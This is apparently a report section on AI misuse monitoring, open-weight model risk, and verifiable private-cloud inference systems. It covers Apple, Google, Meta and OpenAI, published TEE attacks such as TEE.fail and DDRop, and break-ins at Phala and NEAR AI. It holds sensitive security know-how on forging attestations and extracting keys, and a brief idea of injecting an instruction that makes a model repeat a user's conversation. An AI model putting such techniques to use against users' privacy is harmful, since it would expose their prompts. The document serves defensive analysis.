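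Cases that outsiders discover could be used to estimate how much a provider misses:

**share of misuse the provider catches ≈ cases found by both ÷ cases found by outsiders**

If outside investigators found 20 operations that used a company's model, and the company had already caught 8 of them, it would be catching roughly 40% of such operations. This assumes that the cases outsiders find are about as easy for the company to detect as the rest, which may not be true. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than a list of successes, but companies would have to disclose which cases they had missed to make one possible.

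Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. It found only one case involving its Fable or Mythos models, in which someone tried to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The stronger safeguards on those models may have deterred attackers, or the attackers who used them may have been better at avoiding detection.

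Readers of these reports also cannot tell how many innocent people the same systems flagged, and they may far outnumber the attackers. A provider's case studies describe bans that the provider considers correct. Successful appeals reveal some errors, but many people will switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and someone whose conversation a reviewer opened and then cleared may never find out.

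The harm that monitoring prevented is even harder to measure, because it depends on what the attackers did next. The Chinese group may have abandoned its remaining targets or continued with other tools. Anthropic can see only activity on its own service, so it would need information from the victims to know which the group did.

### Will misusers simply run their own models?

A banned user can download an open-weight model and carry on. The best of these trail the best closed models by only about four months, so they are probably more capable than the Claude models that the Chinese group used in September 2025. A government agency could easily afford the hardware. Anthropic notes that free programs such as PentAGI, which direct an AI agent through a break-in, now reproduce much of what the group used. On this view, monitoring inconveniences careless criminals and drives serious ones to models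 that providers can't monitor, while ordinary users lose their privacy.

Some groups use several models. Stop News, a Russian-origin operation, returned after OpenAI exposed it in 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the group was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A provider that bans such a group sees only part of the group's activity and removes only one of its tools.

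But Stop News returned to OpenAI after being caught there once. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark hid their location to use ChatGPT, and the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key to reach a hosted model. These people had strong reasons to avoid being watched, and free alternatives existed, so they must have found the hosted models better, easier to use or both. This evidence is biased, however, because providers can only report on people who still use their models, not those who have already switched to local ones.

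### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing such arguments by marginal risk, which is the harm an open-weight model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search.

Their test begins by specifying the threat, including who would carry it out and how. An analyst then assesses how serious the danger would be without open-weight models and how well existing defences deal with it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open-weight models make the danger worse, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the conclusion. For example, a model that writes convincing scam emails may add little danger if criminals can already write them and spam filters stop most of them.

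The paper applied its test to earlier research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to say how much risk open-weight models added. That was a fair criticism of many alarming claims in early 2024, when AI agents could not yet carry out most of a break-in, but it is not evidence that today's open-weight models are safe.

The result also depends on what the analyst compares a new model with. If each new open-weight model increases what an attacker can do by 5% over the previous one, no single release looks dangerous, but after 14 releases the attacker can do about twice as much (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 2). Comparing each model only with its predecessor would miss this, so it makes sense to compare it with an older baseline as well.

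We can apply the same test to monitoring by asking how much harm a misuser could still do after losing access to hosted models. The answer depends heavily on the type of misuse.

### What people already do with local models

Child sexual abuse imagery is the clearest example of harm that monitoring hosted models cannot prevent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove such imagery, reported in October 2023 that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images to a single dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them to be illegal. Offenders could download image models, adapt them with pictures of real victims and run them offline. Downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones, but this gave children no protection because offenders didn't need the most capable AI.

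The problem has since spread to video. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. These totals do not separate local models from hosted ones, and hosted models contribute to the problem too. In January 2026 the foundation reported finding sexualised images of girls that appeared to have been made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. After a public outcry, xAI restricted Grok's image tools. It could do this because it controlled the model, though it had not prevented the abuse.

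There is less evidence about malware. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write parts of its code, but it turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University. A month earlier, Ukraine's computer emergency team had described a real attack in which malware called LameHug used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to generate commands to run on the victim's computer. But LameHug accessed Qwen through the AI platform Hugging Face, so a company could still have blocked the requests.

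SentinelLABS found at least 201 exposed Ollama servers with instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, although people also remove safeguards for harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction. The small number of confirmed attacks using local models is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a local model leaves no records with a provider. Investigators may learn that one was used only if they seize the attacker's computer or find traces in the malware.

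### When does a head start still help?

Defenders can use a delay of a few months to prepare. Suppose a hosted model becomes able to find a certain kind of software flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in May. If the provider gives security teams access first and watches for attackers, software makers have four months to find and fix those flaws. Anyone who installs the fixes is protected from attackers with the open-weight model. But many people are slow to install them, and attackers will find some flaws that the defenders missed.

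A successful biological attack could kill so many people that a delay would be worth a lot even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Someone without specialist training may need a very capable model to overcome the practical difficulties, so a weaker local model might not be enough. But society cannot reduce its vulnerability to disease as quickly as a company can fix software. The delay helps most if governments use it to tighten checks on synthetic DNA orders, for instance, or to get better at detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines.

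The protection is temporary in both cases. Once someone releases a downloadable model that can give dangerous help, an attacker who is satisfied with it has little need for a stronger closed model. In 2025, gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's leading closed model on biological know-how, which suggests that the remaining lead may sometimes be small. Monitoring therefore has lasting value against the most dangerous uses only if the developers of open-weight models also withhold dangerous abilities, for example by filtering the training data.

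A person planning a shooting does not need a capable model and could easily discuss the plan with a small one on a laptop. But many people don't seem to expect anyone to read their chats. Van Rootselaar used another ChatGPT account even after OpenAI had banned her. Monitoring can find people like her as long as they keep using hosted services, and some may stop as local models become easier to install and referrals to the police become better known.

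## How does a verifiable cloud prevent its operator from reading prompts?

Someone whose question is too private for an ordinary chatbot and too hard for a local model needs a server that can process the prompt without letting its operators read it. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for this purpose in 2024. iPhones, iPads and Macs use it for Apple Intelligence, the company's AI features, when a request needs a larger model than the device can run. Google, Meta and OpenAI have since built services that use similar methods.

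In Apple's verifiable cloud, the user's device first checks that the servers run software with no means of showing the prompt to anyone at Apple. It then encrypts the prompt so that only those servers can decrypt it. The prompt is unencrypted while the model processes it.

### Fingerprints, signatures and keys

The device's check uses two standard cryptographic tools, hash functions and key pairs. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called its fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two programs with the same fingerprint, so a fingerprint identifies an exact version of a program.

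A key pair consists of a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The holder can also sign a statement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

Remote attestation combines these tools. As a server starts up, its hardware records the fingerprints of the software it loads and signs them with a private key that never leaves the chip. NVIDIA, for example, fuses a signing key into each of its Blackwell AI chips during manufacture. The attestation must also cover the public key that users encrypt their prompts with. Otherwise an operator could send a user's device a genuine attestation from a server that keeps prompts private, then supply the public key of another server that copies them.

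### One request, from the phone to the server and back

Suppose the person with the blood test asks their iPhone to explain the PDF, and the phone has to send the request to PCC. The phone must show that it is entitled to use the service without revealing whose it is. Apple does this with single-use credentials based on blind signatures, which let a company sign a number without seeing it.

The phone picks a token, *m*, and disguises it with a random number, *r*, before sending it for signing. The signer raises the disguised token to a secret power, *d*, and the phone then removes the disguise:

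**(m × rᵉ)ᵈ ÷ r = mᵈ**

All these calculations keep only the remainder after division by a public number, *N*. The power *e* is also public, and the signer chooses *d* to reverse its effect.

Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show how this works. Let *N* be 33, *e* be 3 and *d* be 7. If the token is 5 and *r* is 2, the phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7. The signer calculates 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28 when divided by 33, and the phone divides 28 by 2 to get 14. Anyone can confirm that 14 is a valid signature on 5, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. When the phone later presents 5 and 14, the signer can tell that the signature is genuine but cannot connect it to the 7 it signed.

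Next, the phone contacts a load balancer, which spreads requests among servers. The load balancer receives little information beyond which model the phone needs, and it returns a selection of servers that are probably free. The phone checks that each server has a certificate for its hardware and compares the server's attestation with the transparency log. If a server's software is not in the log, the phone does not send it any data.

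The phone then encrypts the question and the PDF, and encrypts the key so that only the servers that passed the check can unlock it. The encrypted request travels through the outside company's relay, which receives the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. Apple's load balancer cannot decrypt it either, and never receives the address.

On the server, a security component called the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying or extracting the private key. The server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer. It then deletes the request, and it periodically clears the memory used for users' data in case anything remains. Data written to the server's disk also becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the Secure Enclave replaces the disk's encryption key and does not keep the old one.

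### Which attack does each of Apple's requirements answer?

One of Apple's five requirements for this design is stateless computation, in which the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. This protects the data from anyone who seeks it later, such as a thief, a litigant or a company that has bought the service.

A promise to delete data can fail because of overlooked equipment. In an ordinary cloud service, the load balancer often decrypts traffic, and an engineer who turns on extra logging to find a fault may accidentally record thousands of requests. Apple therefore requires enforceable guarantees for Private Cloud Compute (PCC), meaning that the data is protected by technical limits rather than staff behaviour. PCC's load balancers don't have the key needed to decrypt requests. Its servers run only software that Apple has signed and approved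 for that particular machine, and they cannot load or generate new code while running.

The ban on privileged runtime access is meant to guard against administrators with emergency powers and criminals who steal their passwords. Engineers usually repair a server through a remote shell, which lets them type commands on it from another computer. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools. The servers also have no general-purpose logging, so engineers see only a fixed set of measurements and records that Apple has reviewed in advance. These limits presumably make faults harder to diagnose, but an engineer who could read any part of a server's memory during an outage could also read prompts.

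Non-targetability requires that an attacker who compromises a server should not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. An attacker might, for example, tamper with a server on its way to the data centre. Apple tries to prevent this by taking high-resolution images of each server's components at the factory, sealing the server and arming a switch that detects tampering. Staff check the server again when it arrives, while an observer from outside the company monitors the process.

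The relay and the blind signatures help here, because the load balancer does not know whose request it is handling. Apple also limits how many servers can decrypt each request. Suppose it has 1,000 servers and the phone encrypts each request for 10 of them, chosen at random. One compromised server could then decrypt at most 1% of requests. For someone who sends 100 requests, the chance that it could decrypt at least one is:

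**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

An attacker who waited long enough might therefore see something from almost any frequent user, but could not choose what or when. They also might not know whose request it was unless the text revealed it. The blood test PDF would, because it includes the patient's name and date of birth.

These protections depend on Apple running the same software it describes to the public. The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is that researchers must be able to inspect that software and confirm that the servers run it.

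### Who can inspect the software?

Apple publishes the software for every version of PCC that handles users' requests, and the transparency log holds a fingerprint of each one. If Apple wanted to send one person's requests to a server that kept prompts, it would have to list that server's software in the log, where researchers could find it.

Researchers might not find a hidden change immediately. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a version to publish the software, although it publishes sooner if the relevant software updates come out first. During that time, researchers may be able to see that a new version exists without being able to examine it. The log would preserve evidence of the change, but the change might still expose some prompts before researchers found it.

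Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published in October 2024, explains how to examine the system. Anyone who has a recent Mac with 16 GB of memory can run a slightly modified version of the server software and send requests to a demonstration model. They can also check the log for consistency, change the software and observe the effects. Apple released the source code for some important parts, including the program on the user's device that checks servers' attestations and the one that filters the records leaving each server. For most of the rest, researchers have only the compiled version, which is much harder for a person to understand.

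Apple offers outsiders up to $1 million for finding a way to run their own code on a PCC server with whatever permissions they want, and up to $250,000 for finding a way to read a user's request outside the protected system. These rewards matter because a public log protects users only if skilled people examine what it lists, which most iPhone owners will never do themselves.

### Running Apple's system in Google's data centres

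Until 2026, PCC ran only on servers Apple built around its own chips. In June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new Apple Intelligence features would run on Google Cloud. Apple had built its latest models using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents, would run on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

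Using Google Cloud created a new problem for Apple, because another company owned the building and the machines. On Apple's own servers, the whole machine is the protected environment. On Google Cloud, Apple relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel processors and NVIDIA's AI chips, along with Google's Titan security chip. The processor can run an entire virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, inside a TEE. The physical machine's operating system then cannot access the virtual machine's memory.

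TEEs sometimes have flaws, so Apple did not want to rely on them alone. It also applies its rules on public inspection and administrator access to the software outside the TEE, including the physical machine's operating system and firmware, the low-level code that controls the hardware. If a flaw in the TEE exposed data, a Google engineer would still have no ordinary way to log in and collect it. Apple also keeps the decryption keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a malicious request cannot attack that machine directly.

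For components that someone could use to extract users' data, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A root of trust is the hardware that all later checks depend on, such as a chip with a built-in signing key. An attacker who stole one company's signing key would still need to defeat the other company's hardware. If each root of trust had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in about one year in 10,000. The real benefit is probably smaller, because someone with physical access to the machine might be able to attack both.

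Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google Cloud machine that belongs to PCC. As with the transparency log, entries can be added but not changed. The ledger makes it easier to catch an attacker who buys a genuine chip and installs it in a modified machine, where the chip could still produce a genuine attestation.

Apple devices send prompts only to software that Apple has approved, so Google cannot install its own version and receive them. Some protections were missing when the service started, however. Apple said it would add them gradually during the summer preview, so early users relied on a system that did not yet fully match its description.

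### How do the other companies' designs compare?

Google launched its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, named two features that would use it. Magic Cue offers timely suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app summarises transcripts. Both send material to Gemini models in the cloud, though users might have expected it to stay on the phone.

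The servers combine ordinary processors with Google's AI chips, called TPUs. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the processors use a TEE from the chipmaker AMD. Google says the TPUs have protection "comparable to a typical TEE" and that administrators cannot get into the software running there. Since one answer may involve several machines, each checks the others' attestations before sharing data. A relay also hides users' internet addresses, and the security company NCC Group examined it as part of an outside review, according to InfoQ (2025).

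Meta had a different reason for building such a system. WhatsApp already encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, and sending them to an ordinary AI service for a summary would undo that protection. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a process much like Apple's. The phone gets an anonymous credential and connects through a relay run by Fastly, an internet services company. It then checks the server's attestation against a log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains. Meta cannot start this process itself because the user has to choose a feature that uses it.

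Having an outside company keep the log makes it harder for Meta to change the record quietly. Besides ordinary software, the log includes the models' weights and, as NCC Group (2025) found when it assessed WhatsApp's message summaries, fingerprints of the standing instructions that Meta gives the model. Logging the instructions is sensible because changing one can change what a model does with a message without changing any program code. Meta also uses the system for WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, which PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* covers.

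OpenAI's Private Inference is much newer. The company introduced the plan at its developer conference on September 29, 2026, about two months before it announced the first customer tests. Faisal reports that prompts and answers stay in isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, and that OpenAI is still adding computing capacity for a wider release. OpenAI has given no date for that release and, according to 凤凰网, no price. Neither article explains what outsiders will be able to inspect, and until they can inspect it, customers have to trust OpenAI's description of the system.

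*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a general design, not a service that people can use. It assumes three parties that do not trust one another: the company that owns the model, the customer who owns the data and the company that owns the servers.

| Design | Who can inspect the code | What goes into a public record | Models | Users covered |
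|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Anyone can examine the published software; source code is available for some parts | Fingerprints of all the software on the servers | Apple's larger cloud models | People using Apple Intelligence features that need the cloud |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Anyone can read the code that sets up encrypted connections; NCC Group reviewed selected parts of the system | A published ledger, with instructions | Gemini models | Users of certain Pixel phone features |
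| Meta's Private Processing | Meta says that users and researchers must be able to audit the system | Fingerprints of software, model weights and standing instructions, in Cloudflare's log | Models that Meta operates | WhatsApp users who choose a feature that uses it |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI promises independent verification; the press reports give no details | No details in the press reports | OpenAI's most capable models | A small group of business customers, in a test |
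| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | The model's owner and the server company; customers too if the code is open source | The design does not depend on a public log | Any model, because the software is generic | None, because it is a design paper |

The table shows a gap between the most widely available systems and the most capable models. Apple, Google and Meta offer consumers private processing mainly for particular features, such as summaries and suggestions. OpenAI plans to offer it for its strongest models, but so far only selected businesses can use it, so the whistleblower with thousands of pages of accounts cannot sign up for Private Inference yet. Faisal reports that Shekar, the OpenAI employee leading the project, calls the test a first step towards "private intelligence for everyone".

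Smaller organisations can build such systems too. Researchers at Stanford found no ready-made software that covered the whole private connection between a laptop and a model on a cloud server. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes their prototype, in which the laptop creates a new key pair for every session. InfoQ now points developers to OpenPCC, an open-source framework for private inference.

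### How can the weights stay secret if the code is public?

A company with a closed model may worry that letting researchers inspect its servers will reveal the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid this by separating the program from the weights. The program is a generic loader that can run many models and contains no secrets, so anyone can safely read it. The weights stay encrypted until the loader is running inside a TEE.

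A key management system holds the key to the weights. It releases the key in the following steps:

1. The loader starts inside the TEE and creates a temporary pair of keys.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the loader's fingerprint and the temporary public key.
3. The key management system checks the signature and confirms that the fingerprint belongs to an approved loader.
4. It encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
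5. The loader uses its temporary private key to open the message, then decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The key management system protects the weights in the same way that the iPhone protects the prompt, by releasing a secret only to software it recognises. Someone who copies the encrypted weights from storage can't use them, but could keep the file in the hope of decrypting it years later, for instance if somebody steals the key or builds a powerful enough quantum computer.

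Everyone also needs to know that the running program matches the source code they have read. If the model's owner alone compiles the program, it could add a function that copies prompts, and a server company that compiles it alone could add one that copies the weights. The example solution that Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. Each party can then compile the program separately and compare the files' fingerprints.

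A public log can include the fingerprint of a model's weights without revealing the weights, as Meta's does. Users can then check whether they are getting the same model as everyone else, but the fingerprint doesn't show how the company trained the model or what the model might do with their text.

### Protecting a model in someone else's data centre

The isolation that keeps an operator from reading prompts can also keep it from stealing a model. An AI company may want to rent servers from a cloud provider, or put its model closer to customers for faster answers, without handing over the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which both sides must pass an attestation check before the rented server receives the key to decrypt the model. The cloud provider's administrators never see the decrypted model.

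NVIDIA reports that inference with these protections runs at up to 98% of normal speed on its newer chips. This is the best result, and it comes from the company that sells the chips.

Security depends heavily on where the AI company keeps the key. The cloud provider's own key management system is the most convenient choice, but the provider could misuse the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe how a criminal who took over the AI company's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit one access rule and decrypt them without attacking the TEE. Keeping the key on the AI company's own machine avoids this but requires skilled engineers to secure it. Creating the key inside a TEE and never letting it leave is the safest option in principle, but also the hardest to build.

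A report by the research organisation RAND strongly recommends using such hardware for the most dangerous models when it is available. RAND's top two security levels, which are meant to withstand theft by leading state-sponsored groups or the most capable governments, require a key created and stored inside the TEE, audited software and protection against physical attacks. An AI company might even train such a model inside a TEE so that its staff could not copy the weights, and might then be unable to read either the model or its customers' prompts.

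Weight protection also lets an AI company withdraw a model from servers it does not own by refusing to release the key the next time they need to load it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list running a model on a customer's premises as one possible use. A hospital could run a closed model in its own building, keeping patient records there while the AI company still controlled the weights. But the hospital would physically possess the machines, so the company's control would depend heavily on how well the TEE resists someone with tools and plenty of time.

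A service that uses TEEs does not necessarily protect its customers' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a version in which the server company decrypts each prompt before passing it into the TEE. This protects the model from the server company but leaves the customer's text as exposed as in an ordinary cloud. A buyer therefore needs to ask where the prompt is decrypted.

### What does the user know, and what do they have to trust?

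If the iPhone's check succeeds, and the hardware and cryptography work as intended, the phone's owner can be confident that the server has genuine, approved hardware and is running software whose fingerprint appears in the public log. The owner can also be confident that only a server that passed the check can decrypt the request.

The phone does not observe the server deleting the blood test. The server deletes it only if the logged software is written to delete requests, and someone has to study the software to establish that. Software containing a mistake that every researcher has overlooked will still have a valid fingerprint and pass the check. The log also does not stop Apple from changing its rules. A future version could keep prompts for a month, perhaps because a government required it, and phones would accept that version if Apple approved and logged it. But researchers would have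 a chance to discover the change before long.

Users also have to trust the chipmaker. InfoQ cites a commenter's objection that the company making a TEE holds the signing keys and could share them, willingly or under legal pressure. Someone with a stolen or shared key could make an unsafe server produce a convincing attestation. Apple designs both the chips and the software for PCC's original servers, so users depend on one company for both. Some services add an outside verifier, but it may not be independent of the chipmaker. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere has a service run by Intel check its servers' attestations. If a server also has an Intel processor, the customer relies on Intel for both the processor and the verification.

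Hardware can reveal data even if nobody has stolen a key. Meta acknowledges that AMD does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as patterns of memory use. The NVIDIA chips Meta started with do not encrypt their memory or the links between chips. Meta argues that the chips' packaging and the speed of the links make interception difficult. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems can encrypt the links between up to eight chips.

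Hiding who sent a request depends on the relay. Fastly knows a WhatsApp user's internet address, and Meta receives the encrypted request. If the two companies combined their records, they might be able to tell who had sent the request and when, though they still could not read it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists these network companies among the parties that users must trust.

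Users also have to trust their own devices. Apple wrote the software that checks its servers, and Meta wrote WhatsApp, which checks Meta's. A malicious update could copy the prompt before encrypting it, and server attestation would not reveal this. A verifiable cloud does not create this risk, since people who run a local model also have to trust their device. However, the company that a cloud user is trying to keep out may also supply the software on their phone.

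The approved software might also be designed to send the operator information about a conversation. Meta says some of the models in Private Processing may classify what users send. It hides the size of the traffic between those models and the rest of the system, because Meta could otherwise infer a classification from it. OpenAI is testing a companion to Private Inference that reports to the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says the companion would normally send only an alert's category and severity, without the customer's text. Attestation can confirm that such a program is running, but the customer still has to decide whether its reports reveal too much.

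## Have verifiable clouds held up against attack and error?

Academic researchers have repeatedly defeated the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that most verifiable clouds depend on, sometimes with equipment that costs less than a phone. In November 2026, two companies that sell TEE-based inference, Phala and NEAR AI, also reported break-ins. Phala was running a server in a mode that bypassed its protection, and NEAR AI had a flaw in the software inside the TEE, so the attackers did not have to defeat the chips.

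### Breaking the hardware

A TEE keeps its part of a server's memory encrypted, so someone who opens the machine should find only scrambled data. Since September 2025, researchers have published four attacks that get around this encryption with a small device attached to the memory. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its ordinary software, such as the operating system. Earlier estimates put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000.

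| Attack | Cost of equipment | Servers affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | The ability to corrupt protected memory or restore its old contents |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 memory | Forged attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with current DDR5 memory | Secret keys, including keys that sign attestations |
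| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 memory | On Intel's TDX, another customer's data and forged attestations |

KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university that developed the Battering RAM attack, says a data centre's maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace. The WireTap attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum. Both attacks worked only on older servers. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix then extended WireTap to current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the new attack, TEE.fail, extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's latest protections. SecurityWeek explained that an attacker could also use the stolen attestation keys against NVIDIA's protection for AI chips.

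In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made servers accept out-of-date data as current. On Intel's TDX, they copied the readable memory of another customer's virtual machine, then restored it so the customer would notice nothing. They also got their own virtual machine, which could contain any backdoor, to pass attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that they showed the copying only in TDX's default mode. The forgery also worked in the stronger optional mode.

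Forged attestations are especially dangerous because the attacker may not need access to the operator's servers. Someone could buy a server with a genuine chip, extract its signing key at home and set up a machine that passes the user's check. They would still have to divert prompts to that machine, which is hard for an outsider but easy for the operator. Users therefore need evidence of where a server is, as well as what it runs. According to the forum post, Google Cloud's attestations contained no real endorsement from Google for TDX or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. Apple's ledger of the Google Cloud machines it uses is one way to address this.

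AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by pointing to an additional memory-encryption feature in some of its processors and urging customers to protect their machines physically. No software or firmware update can fix the vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek.

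Companies that build on these chips have been less careful about the exclusion. An Ars Technica article on the site Wombatech (2025) quotes Meta as saying that TEEs protect against anyone "with physical access to the hardware", and Anthropic as saying that they include protections against physical attacks. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Bruce Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to deal with. That seems right for a verifiable cloud. A chipmaker can reasonably leave physical security to the building's owner, but here the owner is one of the people the user wants to keep out.

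Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls an AMD server's ordinary software could read protected memory or forge attestations. Operators can often fix flaws like this with an update, but the user's device then has to confirm that the server installed it.

Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing both use AMD's technology, and Apple's newer servers in Google's data centres use Intel's. None of these attacks targeted the servers Apple builds around its own chips, so it is unclear how well those servers would resist similar ones. All five attacks were research demonstrations. The equipment for the physical attacks is cheap enough for a hobbyist, so the main obstacle is getting to the right machine, which is easiest for the operator's own staff.

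### The break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI

Phala runs all its inference in TEEs and got most of its traffic through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many AI hosting companies. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos planted fake passwords and links in about two million prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had stolen data from three hosting companies and almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the bait. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. OpenRouter removed three companies, and Miller says Phala was apparently one of them.

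According to Phala's own incident report, as Miller describes it, the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. The server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. Miller believes the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had been using it properly. Phala may have made this mistake more than once, because an open-source developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported that its customer traffic was passing through software left in such a mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens, or pieces of text, a day, but sent none after November 11.

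Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) says that in June an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud API to change other customers' protected virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes and banned the accounts involved. Attestation should reveal such a change, but only to a customer who checks again after the machine has started running.

NEAR AI had the TEE switched on. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says an attacker exploited a vulnerability in SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on NEAR AI's servers. On November 8 the attacker could have watched one server process users' requests, including those sent in confidential mode. From there the attacker downloaded account details for about 100 users and data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not use TEEs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had opened stored conversations from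 its Private Chat service.

The company's report blames SGLang, but Miller's account places more of the responsibility on NEAR AI. The attacker used an administrative function that is meant to have a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own software, let an outside request reach that function.

Attestation could not have warned users, because the server was running the approved program, which contained the mistake. The design probably limited the damage, since the attacker could read only what that server processed during the break-in. The 18 agents outside the TEE, by contrast, had old chats that an attacker could steal.

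An outside company, teemoon, had come close to preventing the break-in. It makes an app for NEAR AI and had been publishing reviews of NEAR AI's software. It noted in August that the administrative functions needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's own software separated them from the internet. But it did not notice the flaw in that software or realise that one of the functions could run an attacker's code.

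### The weakness that four reviewers missed

Venice resells private inference from other companies. A user's app encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and includes a key for the TEE to encrypt the answer with. KTibow, a security researcher, reported in November 2026 that the app sent this key outside the encryption, and that Venice's server rewrote it on every request. A Venice employee, or someone who had broken into Venice, could have substituted their own key and read the answers. KTibow also said that Venice or Phala could add an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation, so that the answer would include the user's messages too.

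The flaw gave attackers an opening, but no theft is known. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had examined the code containing the flaw and missed it. Publishing code makes such a discovery possible, but in this case it took eight months for someone to notice the problem.

Miller knows of only one professional audit in this part of the industry, a 2025 review of dstack, a set of tools that Phala and NEAR AI build on. He also found no provider of this kind with a reward programme that covers its private inference, so a volunteer who finds a serious flaw can expect little or no payment. Apple, by contrast, pays for such reports about Private Cloud Compute (PCC).

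### What professional audits found at Meta and Google

Meta had the security firm Trail of Bits examine WhatsApp's Private Processing before launch. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of which might have let an attacker bypass the system's privacy protections.

Several of the flaws were gaps in attestation. The server loaded some configuration files after the hardware had fingerprinted the software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used one to load a program that copied every message. Phones would still have accepted the attestation. The attestation also wasn't tied to a particular connection. Someone who broke into one TEE once could have saved its attestation and keys, then used them on a fake server indefinitely. The system also relied on the firmware's own report of which security updates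 it had, so compromised firmware could have sent a false report and hidden its known flaws from users' phones.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly. It did not fix the other eight, giving reasons for each, and Trail of Bits rated those as minor or informational. The auditors attributed the serious flaws to mistakes in how Meta had built the system and thought TEEs could support private AI features if companies took enough care. They also expected other companies to make similar mistakes. Outsiders still had difficulty reproducing Meta's software exactly, which they need to do to confirm that the servers run the published code.

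NCC Group, an outside firm, reviewed Google's system from April to September 2025. According to The Hacker News, it found that under certain conditions someone could identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay that hides their internet addresses. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. NCC Group also found three problems in the attestation process that could let an attacker disrupt the service or interfere with its connections. Google was working on them when the review came out.

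NCC Group concluded that users would have strong protection from malicious insiders, and that Google had limited the risk of exposure "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". An employee acting alone has to get past colleagues and technical barriers, but Google itself designs the chips, writes the software and runs the data centres.

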